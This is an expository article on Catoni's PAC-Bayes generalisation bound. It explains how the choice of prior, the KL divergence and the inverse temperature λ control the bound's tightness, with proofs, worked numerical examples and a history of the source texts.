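# Catoni's PAC-Bayes bound and how the prior controls its tightness

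## What a generalisation bound says, and what PAC-Bayes adds

Catoni's PAC-Bayes bound, named after the French mathematician Olivier Catoni, is a theorem of statistical learning theory, which studies when a rule learned from examples will work on new ones. The theorem puts an upper limit on the future error of a predictor drawn at random from a learned distribution, and the limit holds with a probability that the user chooses beforehand. The limit is the error on the training examples plus a penalty that grows as the learned distribution moves away from another distribution, the prior. The user has to fix the prior before looking at the data. The reason for using a prior is easiest to see from the older, simpler guarantees that PAC-Bayes bounds extend.

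### Risk and confidence

In supervised learning, a computer receives n examples, each pairing an input with its correct answer, such as a photograph with the name of the animal in it. The learning method uses these examples to pick one predictor, θ, from a set of candidates that each map inputs to answers. For a neural network with a fixed layout, θ is the list of the network's weights. The standard assumption is that the examples are independent draws from one unknown probability distribution, and that future examples will come from the same distribution.

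A loss function scores each prediction. The 0-1 loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, but everything below holds for any loss between 0 and 1. The population risk R(θ) is the expected loss of θ on a new example, which for the 0-1 loss is its probability of error. We can't compute R(θ) because it depends on the unknown distribution, but we can compute the empirical risk r(θ), the average loss of θ on the n examples in hand.

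A generalisation bound is an inequality that limits R(θ) by computable quantities, chiefly r(θ). It cannot hold with certainty, since any sample may be unusually easy. The user therefore chooses a small number δ, and the bound holds with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the examples. Shawe-Taylor (2021), in *An Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory and PAC-Bayesian Analysis*, compares this to the confidence level of a statistical test and describes δ as the chance that the training set misleads the learner. If a hundred teams each collected their own n examples and computed a bound with δ = 0.05, then on average at least 95 of them would get a bound that lies above the risk. A team cannot tell from its own data whether its bound has failed.

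Guarantees of this kind are called PAC, for "probably approximately correct", and go back to Leslie Valiant's 1984 work. Valiant also required that a computer could find the predictor in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time. Guedj (2019) notes in *A Primer on PAC-Bayesian Learning* that later usage dropped this condition. PAC guarantees apply only to averages. You can't tell from a limit of 0.1 on the error rate which photographs a classifier will get wrong, and Simeone and Romano (2025) use other tools in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* to quantify uncertainty about individual inputs.

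### One predictor, chosen before the data

Take a single predictor θ that someone wrote down before seeing any examples. Its n losses are then independent random numbers between 0 and 1 with mean R(θ), and r(θ) is their average. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how far such an average can stray from its mean. In exponential form it states that, for any positive number λ,

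E[exp(λ(R(θ) − r(θ)))] ≤ exp(λ²/(8n)),

where E is the average over all the data sets one might have drawn. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gets from here to a bound in a few lines. Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative random quantity exceeds a times its mean with probability at most 1/a, shows that R(θ) − r(θ) exceeds a given s with probability at most exp(λ²/(8n) − λs). The choice λ = 4ns makes this as small as possible, namely exp(−2ns²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for s gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

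R(θ) ≤ r(θ) + √(log(1/δ) / (2n)),

with log the natural logarithm. For n = 1000 and δ = 0.05 the added term is 0.039, so a predictor with a training error of 0.26 gets a limit of 0.299. Halving the added term takes four times as many examples.

The inequality's guarantee no longer holds when the training data are used to choose the predictor. In an extreme case, a program stores the training examples and guesses on everything else, so its training error is zero but its risk on new two-class inputs is one half. Much milder selection also breaks the guarantee. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips and each of a hundred predictors gives arbitrary fixed answers, so that each has a risk of exactly 0.5. Any one of them has a less than 1% chance of a training error below 0.461 on 1000 examples, but the chance that at least one of them falls that low is about one in two. If a learner keeps the predictor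 with the lowest training error, Hoeffding's limit for it will be below its true risk about half the time, rather than the stated 5%. The assumption about the losses fails because the same examples that produced the low average were also used to choose the predictor.

### Held-out data and the union bound

The simplest remedy is to hold out some examples, train on the rest, and then measure the finished predictor's error on the held-out examples. These played no part in choosing the predictor, so it counts as fixed and Hoeffding's inequality applies, with n now the number of held-out examples. This is a test-set bound. With 10,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.05, it adds 0.012 to the measured error, however many parameters the predictor has. The drawback is that the held-out examples do not help train the predictor, which hurts when labelled data are scarce. Guedj lists needing no test data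 as a salient advantage of PAC-Bayes bounds. Still, 0.012 is hard to improve on, and it is the natural baseline for more elaborate bounds.

The other remedy is to train on everything and make the inequality hold for all the candidates at once. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities; this is the union bound. With M candidates, each breaking its limit with probability at most exp(−2ns²), the chance that any of them does so is at most M·exp(−2ns²). Solving for s as before gives, with probability at least 1−δ and for every θ simultaneously,

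R(θ) ≤ r(θ) + √((log M + log(1/δ)) / (2n)).

Since this covers every candidate, it covers whichever one is selected using the data. Alquier attributes the log M term to having to learn which of the M predictors is best. This term can add little to the limit on the risk. Take M = 100, n = 1000, δ = 0.05 and a selected predictor with training error 0.26. Here log(100/0.05) is 7.60, and dividing by 2000 and taking the square root gives 0.062, so the limit is 0.322. That is a little over two percentage points above the 0.299 for a single predictor. With ten thousand predictors, the limit would be 0.338.

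For large models, the added term can be too large to be useful, even though M enters only through its logarithm. Consider a network with a million weights, each of which is either +1 or −1. There are 2 to the power 1,000,000 such networks, so log M is about 693,000. With n = 10,000 examples, the added term is √(693,000/20,000), or about 5.9. A guarantee that the error rate is below 5.9 is vacuous, because an error rate can never exceed 1. Even if the network made no training errors, the bound would drop below 1 only at around 347,000 examples, and reaching 0.1 would take about 35 million.

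With real-valued weights, M is infinite and the formula gives no useful bound. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis's classical solution replaces M with a count of the different ways the candidates can label a finite set of inputs. But as Shawe-Taylor and Rivasplata (2018) emphasise in *Statistical Learning Theory*, the resulting penalty is the same for all predictors in the class, so a network that computes something simple receives the same penalty as one that has memorised its training set.

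### Unequal shares: the prior

The union bound hands every candidate the same share, δ/M, of the permitted failure probability. Nothing in the argument requires the shares to be equal. Let π be any probability distribution over the candidates, chosen before the data, and apply Hoeffding's inequality to each θ with failure probability π(θ)·δ. The shares add up to δ, so with probability at least 1−δ, for every θ,

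R(θ) ≤ r(θ) + √((log(1/π(θ)) + log(1/δ)) / (2n)).

McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, calls this perhaps the simplest example of a PAC-Bayesian theorem. The distribution π is the prior. If π is uniform over M candidates, log(1/π(θ)) equals log M, which gives the ordinary union bound.

An unequal prior gives more weight to the predictors that the user expects to do well. Suppose that in the example with a hundred candidates the user has reason to favour ten of them and divides half the prior weight among those ten, so that each has weight 0.05. If one of the ten wins with training error 0.26, the limit is 0.315, compared with 0.322 under the uniform prior. If one of the other ninety wins with the same training error, the limit is 0.324. A bad prior loosens the limit but does not invalidate it, so McAllester can use domain knowledge without assuming that it is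 correct.

### From predictors to distributions

The weighted version still works only for a finite or countable list of candidates. If a predictor's weights are real numbers and the prior is a smooth density such as a Gaussian, every individual setting of the weights has prior probability zero, and log(1/0) is infinite. PAC-Bayes theory avoids this problem by having the learner use the data to choose a probability distribution ρ over the candidates, called the posterior, instead of a single predictor. Each prediction uses a fresh draw of θ from ρ. The guarantee then applies to the average of R(θ) over θ drawn from ρ, and its training error term is the average of r(θ) over the same distribution.

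In place of log(1/π(θ)) there now stands the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL term,

KL(ρ‖π) = average over θ drawn from ρ of log(ρ(θ)/π(θ)),

with densities in place of probabilities when θ is continuous. It is zero when ρ and π coincide and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if ρ gives weight to something that π rules out. A case with three predictors shows how it works:

| Predictor | Prior π | Posterior ρ | log(ρ/π) | ρ·log(ρ/π) |
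|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | −1.609 | −0.161 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.916 | −0.092 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.163 | 0.931 |

The last column adds up to KL(ρ‖π) = 0.678. Most of it comes from C, where the posterior puts much more weight than the prior does. Swapping the two distributions gives KL(π‖ρ) = 0.743, so the KL term is not a distance in the strict sense.

If the posterior puts all its weight on C, the sum has one remaining term, 1·log(1/0.25), which is log 4, or 1.386. In general, if the posterior puts all its weight on one predictor θ in a finite set, KL(ρ‖π) = log(1/π(θ)), which is the penalty in the weighted union bound. With a uniform prior over M candidates, this is log M.

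The KL term is smaller when the posterior is spread over more predictors. If the prior is uniform over M predictors and the posterior is uniform over K of them, the KL term is log(M/K). McAllester singles out the case where very many predictors have similar training error as the one where a predictor drawn at random from the posterior has a better guarantee than any single choice. For the network with a million two-valued weights, suppose that 2 to the power 990,000 of the possible networks fit the training data about equally well. These are a tiny fraction of them all, but a posterior spread evenly over them has a KL term of about 6,900, compared with 693,000 for a posterior on any one of them.

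Drawing a predictor at random is odd in practice, since people usually want one fixed classifier. Alquier lists an alternative, in which the predictors are averaged or vote with weights ρ. In two-class problems, whenever the weighted vote is wrong, predictors holding at least half of the weight are wrong. The vote's error rate is therefore at most twice the average error rate under ρ, so the guarantee carries over with an extra factor of two. As one would expect, the vote often does better than the random draw, but in 2003 McAllester still listed proving a better guarantee for it as an open problem.

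PAC-Bayes theory takes the words "prior" and "posterior" from Bayesian statistics but uses them differently. A Bayesian posterior follows from the prior and a model of the data by Bayes' rule, and its validity depends on both being right. In PAC-Bayes, the prior need not express a belief. Guedj describes it as a way to structure the set of predictors by giving more weight to those with some desirable property, such as sparsity. The posterior can be any distribution, however the learner arrived at it. The only restriction is that the prior must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound.

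### The first PAC-Bayes theorems

*A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997) gave the earliest result of this type. The physicist David MacKay had conjectured that a model's "evidence", the probability it assigns to the observed data, is linked to how well it generalises. Shawe-Taylor, in *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, presents the 1997 paper as the first formal version of that link. The paper's bound depended on the number of dimensions and on the volume of a sphere that fits inside the version space, the set of predictors that make no error on the training data.

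McAllester (1998), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, built on those remarks and allowed an arbitrary prior over an arbitrary set of predictors. The journal version, McAllester (1999), gives the motive: to let a prior carry information about the situations the user expects, while keeping a guarantee for every situation with independent examples. It offers the theorems as an alternative to the Vapnik-Chervonenkis approach for predictors with parameters. The form with the KL term appears in McAllester's 2003 paper. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1−δ and for all posteriors ρ simultaneously,

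E_ρ[R(θ)] ≤ E_ρ[r(θ)] + √((KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ) + log n + 2) / (2n − 1)),

where E_ρ is the average over θ drawn from ρ.

On the example with a hundred predictors, this bound does worse than the union bound. With a uniform prior and a posterior that puts all its probability on the selected predictor, the limit is 0.351, compared with 0.322 for the union bound, because the terms log n + 2 outweigh everything else at that scale. Spreading the posterior does not help enough, since the limit would be 0.337 even with a KL term of zero. The bound does better than the union bound on the million-weight network. With n = 10,000 and the posterior spread over 2^990,000 networks, the added term falls from 5.9 to 0.59. The guarantee is still poor, but it is no longer vacuous if the training error is low. It depends entirely on the assumption that so many good networks exist. Catoni's bound uses the same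 ingredients, but its penalty is proportional to the KL term instead of growing with its square root.

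## Catoni's bound: statement, proof and origin

The version of the bound in common use today takes one line. Assume that the examples are independent and that losses lie between 0 and 1. Before seeing the data, the user fixes a prior π, a positive number λ and a failure probability δ. Then, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the examples, for all posteriors ρ simultaneously,

E_ρ[R(θ)] ≤ E_ρ[r(θ)] + λ/(8n) + (KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ))/λ.

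As in McAllester's bound, the two averages are the risk and the training error under ρ. The term λ/(8n) accounts for the possibility that the sample happens to be easy. It is the same for every posterior and shrinks as n grows. The remaining term increases with the posterior's distance from the prior and with the required confidence. A larger λ reduces this term but increases λ/(8n). For losses between 0 and C, Alquier multiplies λ/(8n) by C². Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, remarks that a physicist would call λ an inverse temperature, and the name is now common.

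In the earlier example of a hundred predictors, with a uniform prior and a winning training error of 0.26, the KL term is log 100 whichever predictor wins. The user can therefore work out the best λ in advance, which is 247. Both λ/(8n) and the last term then equal 0.031, and the limit is 0.322. The union bound gives the same limit, while McAllester's 2003 bound gave 0.351. A badly chosen λ raises the limit, to 0.349 with λ = 100 and 0.393 with λ = 1000.

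### The proof

Alquier's proof has four steps. The first concerns a single predictor θ, picked without the data. With E_S for the average over samples, the exponential form of Hoeffding's inequality, given earlier, is

E_S[exp(λ(R(θ) − r(θ)))] ≤ exp(λ²/(8n)).

This follows from a calculation about one example. Let U be the loss on that example and μ its mean, and let f(t) be the logarithm of the average of exp(t(μ − U)). Both f and its slope are zero at t = 0. The second derivative of f at t is the variance of U after its distribution is reweighted in proportion to exp(−tU). Since U lies between 0 and 1, this variance is at most 1/4, so f(t) is at most t²/8. Catoni (2012), in *PAC-Bayesian learning bounds*, writes out this expansion with its exact remainder. Each example enters R(θ) − r(θ) with weight 1/n, so t = λ/n. Because the examples are independent, their n contributions add up to at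 most n·(λ/n)²/8 = λ²/(8n).

The bound does not require the examples to share one distribution. The 2007 monograph assumes only that they are independent, and defines R(θ) as the expected error averaged over the n examples' own distributions.

It helps to put everything on one side and give it a name:

W(θ) = exp(λ(R(θ) − r(θ)) − λ²/(8n)).

W(θ) is large when the training error of θ is far below its risk. For each fixed θ, E_S[W(θ)] ≤ 1.

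The second step averages over the prior. Since E_S[W(θ)] is at most 1 for every θ, its average over θ drawn from π is also at most 1. W(θ) is never negative, so Fubini's theorem lets us swap the two averages. Therefore W̄ = E_π[W(θ)], which is one number for each sample, satisfies E_S[W̄] ≤ 1. The swap requires π to be the same distribution for every sample.

So far the argument covers an average over the prior, but the user wants to know about the posterior. The third step makes the change with a formula that Alquier credits to Solomon Kullback for finite sets of predictors and to Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan in general. For any bounded function h of θ,

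log E_π[exp(h(θ))] = the maximum over all ρ of (E_ρ[h(θ)] − KL(ρ‖π)).

Its proof is short. Write Z for E_π[exp(h(θ))]. Reweighting the prior by exp(h) gives a new distribution, π_h(θ) = π(θ)·exp(h(θ))/Z. For any ρ, the definition of the KL divergence gives

KL(ρ‖π_h) = E_ρ[log(ρ(θ)/π(θ)) − h(θ) + log Z] = KL(ρ‖π) − E_ρ[h(θ)] + log Z.

KL(ρ‖π_h) is never negative, so E_ρ[h(θ)] − KL(ρ‖π) cannot exceed log Z. The two are equal when ρ = π_h, because KL(ρ‖π_h) is then zero.

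The three predictors A, B and C from the earlier table, with prior probabilities 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, can be used for a numerical check. Let h be 0 for A and B and 2 for C, so that log Z is about 0.954. The posterior in the table, with probabilities 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, has an average h of 1.6 and a KL term of 0.678, so the difference is 0.922. The difference is largest for the posterior π_h, with probabilities of about 0.19, 0.10 and 0.71, where it equals log Z.

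Now let h be log W(θ), which is bounded because R and r lie between 0 and 1. For every posterior ρ,

λ(E_ρ[R(θ)] − E_ρ[r(θ)]) − λ²/(8n) − KL(ρ‖π) ≤ log W̄.

W̄ is never negative and its average over samples is at most 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. On every other sample, log W̄ is at most log(1/δ). Replacing log W̄ with log(1/δ), dividing by λ and rearranging gives Catoni's bound.

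The proof also shows why the bound holds for all posteriors at once. Whether a sample is bad depends only on W̄, which does not involve the posterior. All posteriors satisfy their limits if and only if W̄ is at most 1/δ. A user can therefore train a thousand networks with different methods, compute the bound for each with the same π and λ, and report the smallest without correcting for the number of networks.

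This freedom does not extend to λ, because W̄ depends on λ. Trying k values of λ requires listing them beforehand and applying the union bound to them. In Alquier's version, log(k/δ) replaces log(1/δ), so trying ten values loosens the bound as much as adding 2.3 to the KL term.

### Why the prior must come before the data

W(θ) is like the payout on a one-euro bet that the training error of θ will come out too low, where the average payout is at most one euro. The prior is how a gambler divides one euro among these bets, and W̄ is the total payout. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the total payout reaches twenty euros is at most 5%. This limit may not hold if the gambler divides the money after seeing the results, that is, if the prior depends on the training data.

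An extreme case shows how badly the bound can fail. Suppose someone labels photographs "yes" or "no" by tossing a fair coin, so every predictor has a risk of exactly 0.5 on new photographs. The candidate predictors are all the ways of answering yes or no to every possible photograph, and under the prior, each answer is decided by a separate fair coin toss. The learner's posterior is the prior restricted to the candidates that correctly label all 1000 training photographs, which are all different, so its training error is zero.

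Only a fraction 2^−1000 of the prior's weight survives this removal, so the KL term is 1000·log 2, or 693. The user knows this value in advance, so they can set λ to its best value, 2,360. With δ = 0.05, the bound is then 0.59. It holds, since the risk is 0.5, but it is useless, as expected when there is nothing to learn.

Suppose instead that the user looks at the posterior and uses it as the prior. The KL term is then zero, and with λ = 155 the bound is 0.039. The true risk is still 0.5, so the bound fails for every possible sample instead of for at most 5% of them.

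If the prior is picked after seeing the sample, the proof fails at the step that swaps the two averages. With the original prior and λ = 155, W̄ is 0.997 on every sample, consistent with the requirement that its average be at most 1. With the prior picked afterwards, W̄ is exp(77.5 − 3.0), or about 10^32, on every sample. E_S[W(θ)] is still at most 1 for any fixed predictor, but this no longer bounds the average of W̄, because the prior's weights now depend on the sample.

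Milder forms of this can also invalidate the bound. In the earlier example of a hundred predictors and coin-flip labels, a user who puts the whole prior on whichever predictor did best gets Hoeffding's limit for a single predictor, which failed for the best predictor about half the time. The user can't detect the problem from the size of the KL term, because choosing the prior afterwards is what makes that term small.

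The prior must not depend on the n examples used in the bound, but it may depend on the design of the network, on older data sets or on further examples that the user leaves out of r(θ). It may even depend on the unknown distribution of the data, and Catoni's monograph makes heavy use of such priors under the name of localisation.

### A single draw, and the average over samples

Many users would rather draw one predictor and keep it than draw afresh for each new input. For them there is a version of the bound with the same ingredients. Fix a rule that turns each sample into a posterior ρ, and draw one predictor θ̃ from it. With probability at least 1−δ over the sample and the draw together,

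R(θ̃) ≤ r(θ̃) + λ/(8n) + (log(ρ(θ̃)/π(θ̃)) + log(1/δ))/λ.

This version of the bound uses the training error of θ̃ alone and replaces the KL term, which is the average log ratio, with the log ratio at θ̃. In the table of three predictors, the log ratio for A is negative, so drawing A reduces the penalty.

The proof starts from E_S[W̄] ≤ 1 and does not need the Donsker-Varadhan formula. The average of W(θ) over π is at least the average of W(θ)·π(θ)/ρ(θ) over ρ. So W(θ̃)·π(θ̃)/ρ(θ̃), averaged over samples S and draws θ̃ from ρ, is at most 1, and Markov's inequality gives the result.

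This version holds for one rule at a time, whereas the main bound covers all posteriors at once. Drawing a hundred predictors and keeping the best is a different rule from drawing once. The distribution of the kept predictor has density at most a hundred times that of ρ, so adding log 100 to the log ratio restores the guarantee.

The single-draw bound generally varies from draw to draw. For the Gibbs posterior, the distribution that minimises the main bound, Catoni shows that the single-draw bound is the same for every draw and equals the bound on the average error. This is because log(ρ(θ)/π(θ)) then equals −λ r(θ) plus a constant, so the training error cancels.

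A user may also want to average the predictions, for example when forecasting a number. If the loss is a convex function of the prediction, as squared error is, then by Jensen's inequality the risk of the averaged prediction is at most the average risk under ρ. Alquier uses this to extend the main bound to averaged predictors with no extra factor. A classifier's error rate is not convex in the prediction, so majority votes still need the factor of two.

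A further variant drops the confidence level and averages over samples. For any rule that produces ρ from the data,

E_S[E_ρ[R(θ)]] ≤ E_S[E_ρ[r(θ)] + λ/(8n) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ].

The proof uses Jensen's inequality instead of Markov's, which removes the log(1/δ) term. With a KL term of log 100 and n = 1000, the best λ is 192 and the added terms come to 0.048, compared with 0.062 in the version with 95% confidence. Strictly speaking, this is not a PAC bound. Alquier recalls a talk in which the statistician Alexandre Tsybakov proposed the name "EAC", for "expectedly approximately correct".

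The smaller number guarantees nothing about the sample in hand, and Catoni warns against using it to choose between predictors. One random quantity can have a higher average than another and still be lower most of the time. For example, a quantity that is 0 on nine samples out of ten and 10 on the tenth has an average of 1. This is above a constant of 0.5, but the quantity itself is below 0.5 on nine samples out of ten.

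### Which text, which bound

The citation "Catoni 2004" can mean either of two texts. One is *Statistical Learning Theory and Stochastic Optimization*, which Springer published in 2004. It contains the lecture notes from Catoni's course at the 31st Probability Summer School in Saint-Flour, which ran from 8 to 25 July 2001 according to Picard's *Preface* to the volume. Catoni's web page has a draft. The other is a preprint, *A PAC-Bayesian approach to adaptive classification*, which Catoni wrote in August 2003 and revised in October 2004.

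Both deal with Gibbs-type posteriors. In the lecture notes, the chapter *Gibbs estimators* (Catoni, 2004) covers density estimation, classification and least-squares regression. The next chapter covers randomised rules for pattern recognition and bounds on the complexity of the Gibbs estimator. "Catoni (2004)" in the 2007 monograph refers to these notes. The monograph cites page 160 for the proof of the Donsker-Varadhan formula and pages 50 to 54 for a decomposition of the KL divergence. In the Saint-Flour volume, page 160 is in the section on a randomised rule for pattern recognition, and an appendix on that decomposition begins on page 50.

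Alquier, on the other hand, traces the bound with λ/(8n) to the preprint and calls it "essentially due to Catoni". The preprint's own bound is slightly different, because its Lemma 4.3 uses Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for the variance V of the loss across examples. The leading term in Bernstein's inequality is λV/(2n), where Hoeffding's has λ/(8n). The two terms are equal when V is 1/4, its largest possible value. The modern bound is therefore somewhat looser for predictors with a small loss variance, but its formula and proof are shorter.

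Catoni writes in the monograph that earlier versions of the study used a Bernstein bound, but that keeping the exact exponential moment of the 0-1 loss turned out simpler and tighter. The resulting Theorem 1.2.6 is also widely known as Catoni's bound. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the 0-1 loss in this theorem gives the looser form with λ/(8n).

| Text | Date | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
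| Saint-Flour lecture notes | course 2001, published 2004 | proof of the Donsker-Varadhan formula; complexity bounds for the Gibbs estimator |
| Preprint on adaptive classification | August 2003, revised October 2004 | the PAC-Bayes bound, by way of Bernstein's inequality |
| Catoni's monograph | 2007 | the bound with the exact exponential moment of the 0-1 loss |
| Alquier's tutorial | 2021 | the form with λ/(8n), by way of Hoeffding's inequality |

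All of Catoni's versions in this list come from work on classification, where a prediction is right or wrong. Alquier's *PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Randomized Empirical Risk Minimizers* extended the classification theorems to more general problems of statistical inference. The form with λ/(8n) needs only a bounded loss. These inequalities give different limits for the same posterior and prior, so when a paper reports a number from "Catoni's bound", it helps to check which one it used.

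### The prior as a code

In his 2012 notes, Catoni explains that "prior" simply means "non-random". He treats choosing a prior as choosing a representation for the predictors, much like choosing a code for messages, rather than as expressing a belief about which predictor is right.

A prior on a finite or countable list of predictors corresponds to a code that names each predictor with a string of zeros and ones, where no name is the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality shows that, up to rounding, name lengths of log₂(1/π(θ)) bits are possible for any probability distribution π, and that any workable set of lengths comes from a probability distribution or from weights that sum to less than one. Choosing a prior therefore means choosing which predictors get the few short names. Before rounding, a uniform prior over a hundred predictors gives each a name of 6.6 bits, and a prior weight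 of 0.05 gives a name of 4.3 bits.

For a posterior concentrated on a single predictor, the KL term is the length of that predictor's name in bits times log 2. With λ = 247, each extra bit adds 0.0028 to the bound.

If a code is good when it gives short names to what people often need to send, a prior is good when it gives weight to the predictors that learning tends to produce. For the bound averaged over samples, Catoni makes this precise. Let ρ̄ be the average of the posterior ρ over all the samples one might have drawn. Then

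E_S[KL(ρ‖π)] = E_S[KL(ρ‖ρ̄)] + KL(ρ̄‖π).

Only the last term depends on the prior, and it is zero when π = ρ̄. The remaining term is the mutual information between the sample and the predictor drawn from the posterior, which measures how much one can learn about the data from the predictor. No prior can bring the average KL term below this mutual information.

Suppose a learning method outputs predictor A on half of all samples and predictor B on the other half. Then ρ̄ gives each of them probability one half, and with ρ̄ as the prior the KL term is log 2, or 0.69, on every sample. A uniform prior over a hundred predictors gives log 100, or 4.61. The extra 3.91 comes from the weight this prior puts on the ninety-eight predictors that the method never outputs.

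This ideal prior is valid because it does not depend on the sample, but computing it requires knowing the data distribution. Catoni therefore uses flatter priors, which have a larger KL term.

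## How the bound trades training error against distance from the prior

After fixing the prior, the user has two more choices to make: λ, which may not depend on the data, and the posterior ρ, which may. Take λ as given for now. Only two terms of Catoni's bound involve ρ, so the best posterior is the one that minimises

E_ρ[r(θ)] + KL(ρ‖π)/λ.

A posterior that puts all its weight on the predictor with the lowest training error minimizes the training error term, but it may be far from the prior. Setting the posterior equal to the prior makes the KL term zero, but the average training error is then only that of a predictor drawn at random from the prior. The parameter λ sets the trade-off between the two terms, so a change in the posterior that adds 1 to the KL term tightens the bound if it lowers the average training error by more than 1/λ.

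*How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to work by hand, with 500 training examples and two predictors. One predictor makes no training errors, and the other is wrong on half of the examples. The prior gives each a probability of one half, and δ is 0.05. The paper uses λ for the temperature, but here λ is the inverse temperature, so the paper's value of 0.01 corresponds to λ = 100.

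### The Gibbs posterior

Suppose the posterior moves a small amount of weight ε from predictor B to predictor A. The average training error changes by ε(r(A) − r(B)). To first order, the KL term changes by ε times the difference between log(ρ(A)/π(A)) and log(ρ(B)/π(B)). At the minimum, no such move can lower the total, so the quantity

r(θ) + (1/λ)·log(ρ(θ)/π(θ))

must be the same for every predictor. Solving for ρ gives the Gibbs posterior,

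ρ̂(θ) = π(θ)·exp(−λ r(θ))/Z, where Z = E_π[exp(−λ r(θ))].

Each additional mistake on the training set raises r(θ) by 1/n, which multiplies the predictor's weight by exp(−λ/n). With λ = 100 and n = 500, that factor is 0.82. The bad predictor in the example makes 250 mistakes, so its weight is multiplied by exp(−50), which is almost zero.

The balancing argument shows only that no small move helps. The Donsker-Varadhan formula from the proof of the bound settles the rest. With h(θ) = −λ r(θ), its derivation gives, for every posterior ρ,

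E_ρ[r(θ)] + KL(ρ‖π)/λ = −(1/λ)·log Z + KL(ρ‖ρ̂)/λ.

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when ρ is the Gibbs posterior. Adding the two terms of the bound that do not involve ρ gives the smallest value the bound can take for a given λ:

−(1/λ)·log E_π[exp(−λ r(θ))] + λ/(8n) + log(1/δ)/λ.

This formula contains no posterior and depends on the data only through how the prior spreads its weight over training errors, so the prior alone limits how good the guarantee can be for a given sample. Catoni notes that the Gibbs posterior also minimises the 2007 version of the bound.

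The identity also shows that any posterior ρ other than the Gibbs posterior ρ̂ gives a bound exactly KL(ρ‖ρ̂)/λ above the minimum. Sampling from the Gibbs posterior of a large model is hard, and Alquier describes a common alternative, minimising the bound over Gaussian distributions only. Statisticians call the result a variational approximation, and its bound is still valid.

In the two-predictor example, the good predictor receives weight 1/(1 + exp(−λ/2)). The table shows the resulting bound for six values of λ.

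| λ | Weight on the good predictor | KL term | Training error + KL/λ | λ/(8n) | log(1/δ)/λ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.030 | 0.219 | 0.000 | 2.996 | 3.215 |
| 5 | 0.924 | 0.425 | 0.123 | 0.001 | 0.599 | 0.723 |
| 20 | above 0.999 | 0.693 | 0.035 | 0.005 | 0.150 | 0.189 |
| 100 | above 0.999 | 0.693 | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.062 |
| 121 | above 0.999 | 0.693 | 0.006 | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.061 |
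| 1000 | above 0.999 | 0.693 | 0.001 | 0.250 | 0.003 | 0.254 |

### Small λ, large λ and free energy

As λ approaches zero, training errors have little effect on the weights, and the posterior approaches the prior. The sum of training error and KL/λ approaches the prior's average training error, which is 0.25 in the example. The bound is still useless, because log(1/δ)/λ grows without limit.

As λ grows, the posterior concentrates on the predictors with the lowest training error and divides its probability among them in the proportions the prior gave them. The KL term rises towards log(1/p), where p is the prior's total probability on those predictors, and never exceeds it. In the example, p is one half and the limit is log 2, or 0.693. Catoni points out that with the 0-1 loss p is always positive, since the training error of a classifier can take only finitely many values. The KL term therefore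 has a finite, though possibly very high, limit even under a smooth prior over real-valued weights, where each setting of the weights has probability zero.

The same trade-off appears in physics, where a large collection of particles tends towards low-energy arrangements but heat spreads it over many arrangements. At a fixed temperature, the distribution over arrangements minimises the free energy, which is the average energy minus the temperature times the entropy. In learning, predictors correspond to arrangements, training error to energy, 1/λ to temperature, and minus the KL term to entropy. The minimising distribution is then the Gibbs posterior, named after the physicist J. Willard Gibbs, and its free energy is −(1/λ)·log Z.

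Catoni's monograph, subtitled *The Thermodynamics of Statistical Learning*, explains in its introduction that the analogy is meant to relate the lowest training error to the lowest population risk. Both are minima, and minima of random quantities are awkward to analyse. The free energy is smoother, and at a low enough temperature the system fluctuates little around its ground state, the arrangement with the lowest energy. The analogy has no counterpart for λ/(8n), however. Cooling a physical system only brings it closer to its ground state, but increasing λ in the bound also increases this term.

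Plotting the average training error of the Gibbs posterior against its inverse temperature γ gives a curve. The area under this curve from γ = 0 to γ = λ is −log Z, an identity from statistical mechanics that Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025) show in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*. The free energy is this area divided by λ, which is the average height of the curve. The KL term is the area between the curve and the horizontal line through its value at γ = λ.

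In the example, the training error starts at 0.25 and falls to 0.003 at γ = 10. At λ = 20 the posterior's training error is about 0.00002, but the bound uses the average over the range from 0 to 20, which is 0.035. A good guarantee therefore requires the training error to fall while λ is still small. Maurer and colleagues write that earlier work on generalisation seems to have overlooked the identity. Catoni's monograph does use it, though for the population risk instead of the training error.

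### The best λ for a given KL term

Write K for KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ). For a fixed posterior, λ affects only the sum λ/(8n) + K/λ. Its derivative, 1/(8n) − K/λ², is zero when

λ = √(8nK).

The two terms are then equal, and together they come to

√(K/(2n)) = √((KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ))/(2n)).

Catoni's bound gives the smallest gap between training error and limit when λ = √(8nK). In the example, K is 0.693 + 2.996 = 3.689, so the best λ is 121 and the gap is 0.061. For the Gibbs posterior, the KL term in K changes with λ, so λ = √(8nK) is an equation that has to be solved for λ. This makes no difference in the example, because the KL term is within 0.001 of log 2 for every λ from 20 upwards.

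A moderate error in λ widens the gap only a little. If λ is c times its best value, the gap grows by a factor of (c + 1/c)/2. Halving or doubling the best λ therefore widens the gap by 25%, while λ = 1000 in the table is about eight times too large and more than quadruples it.

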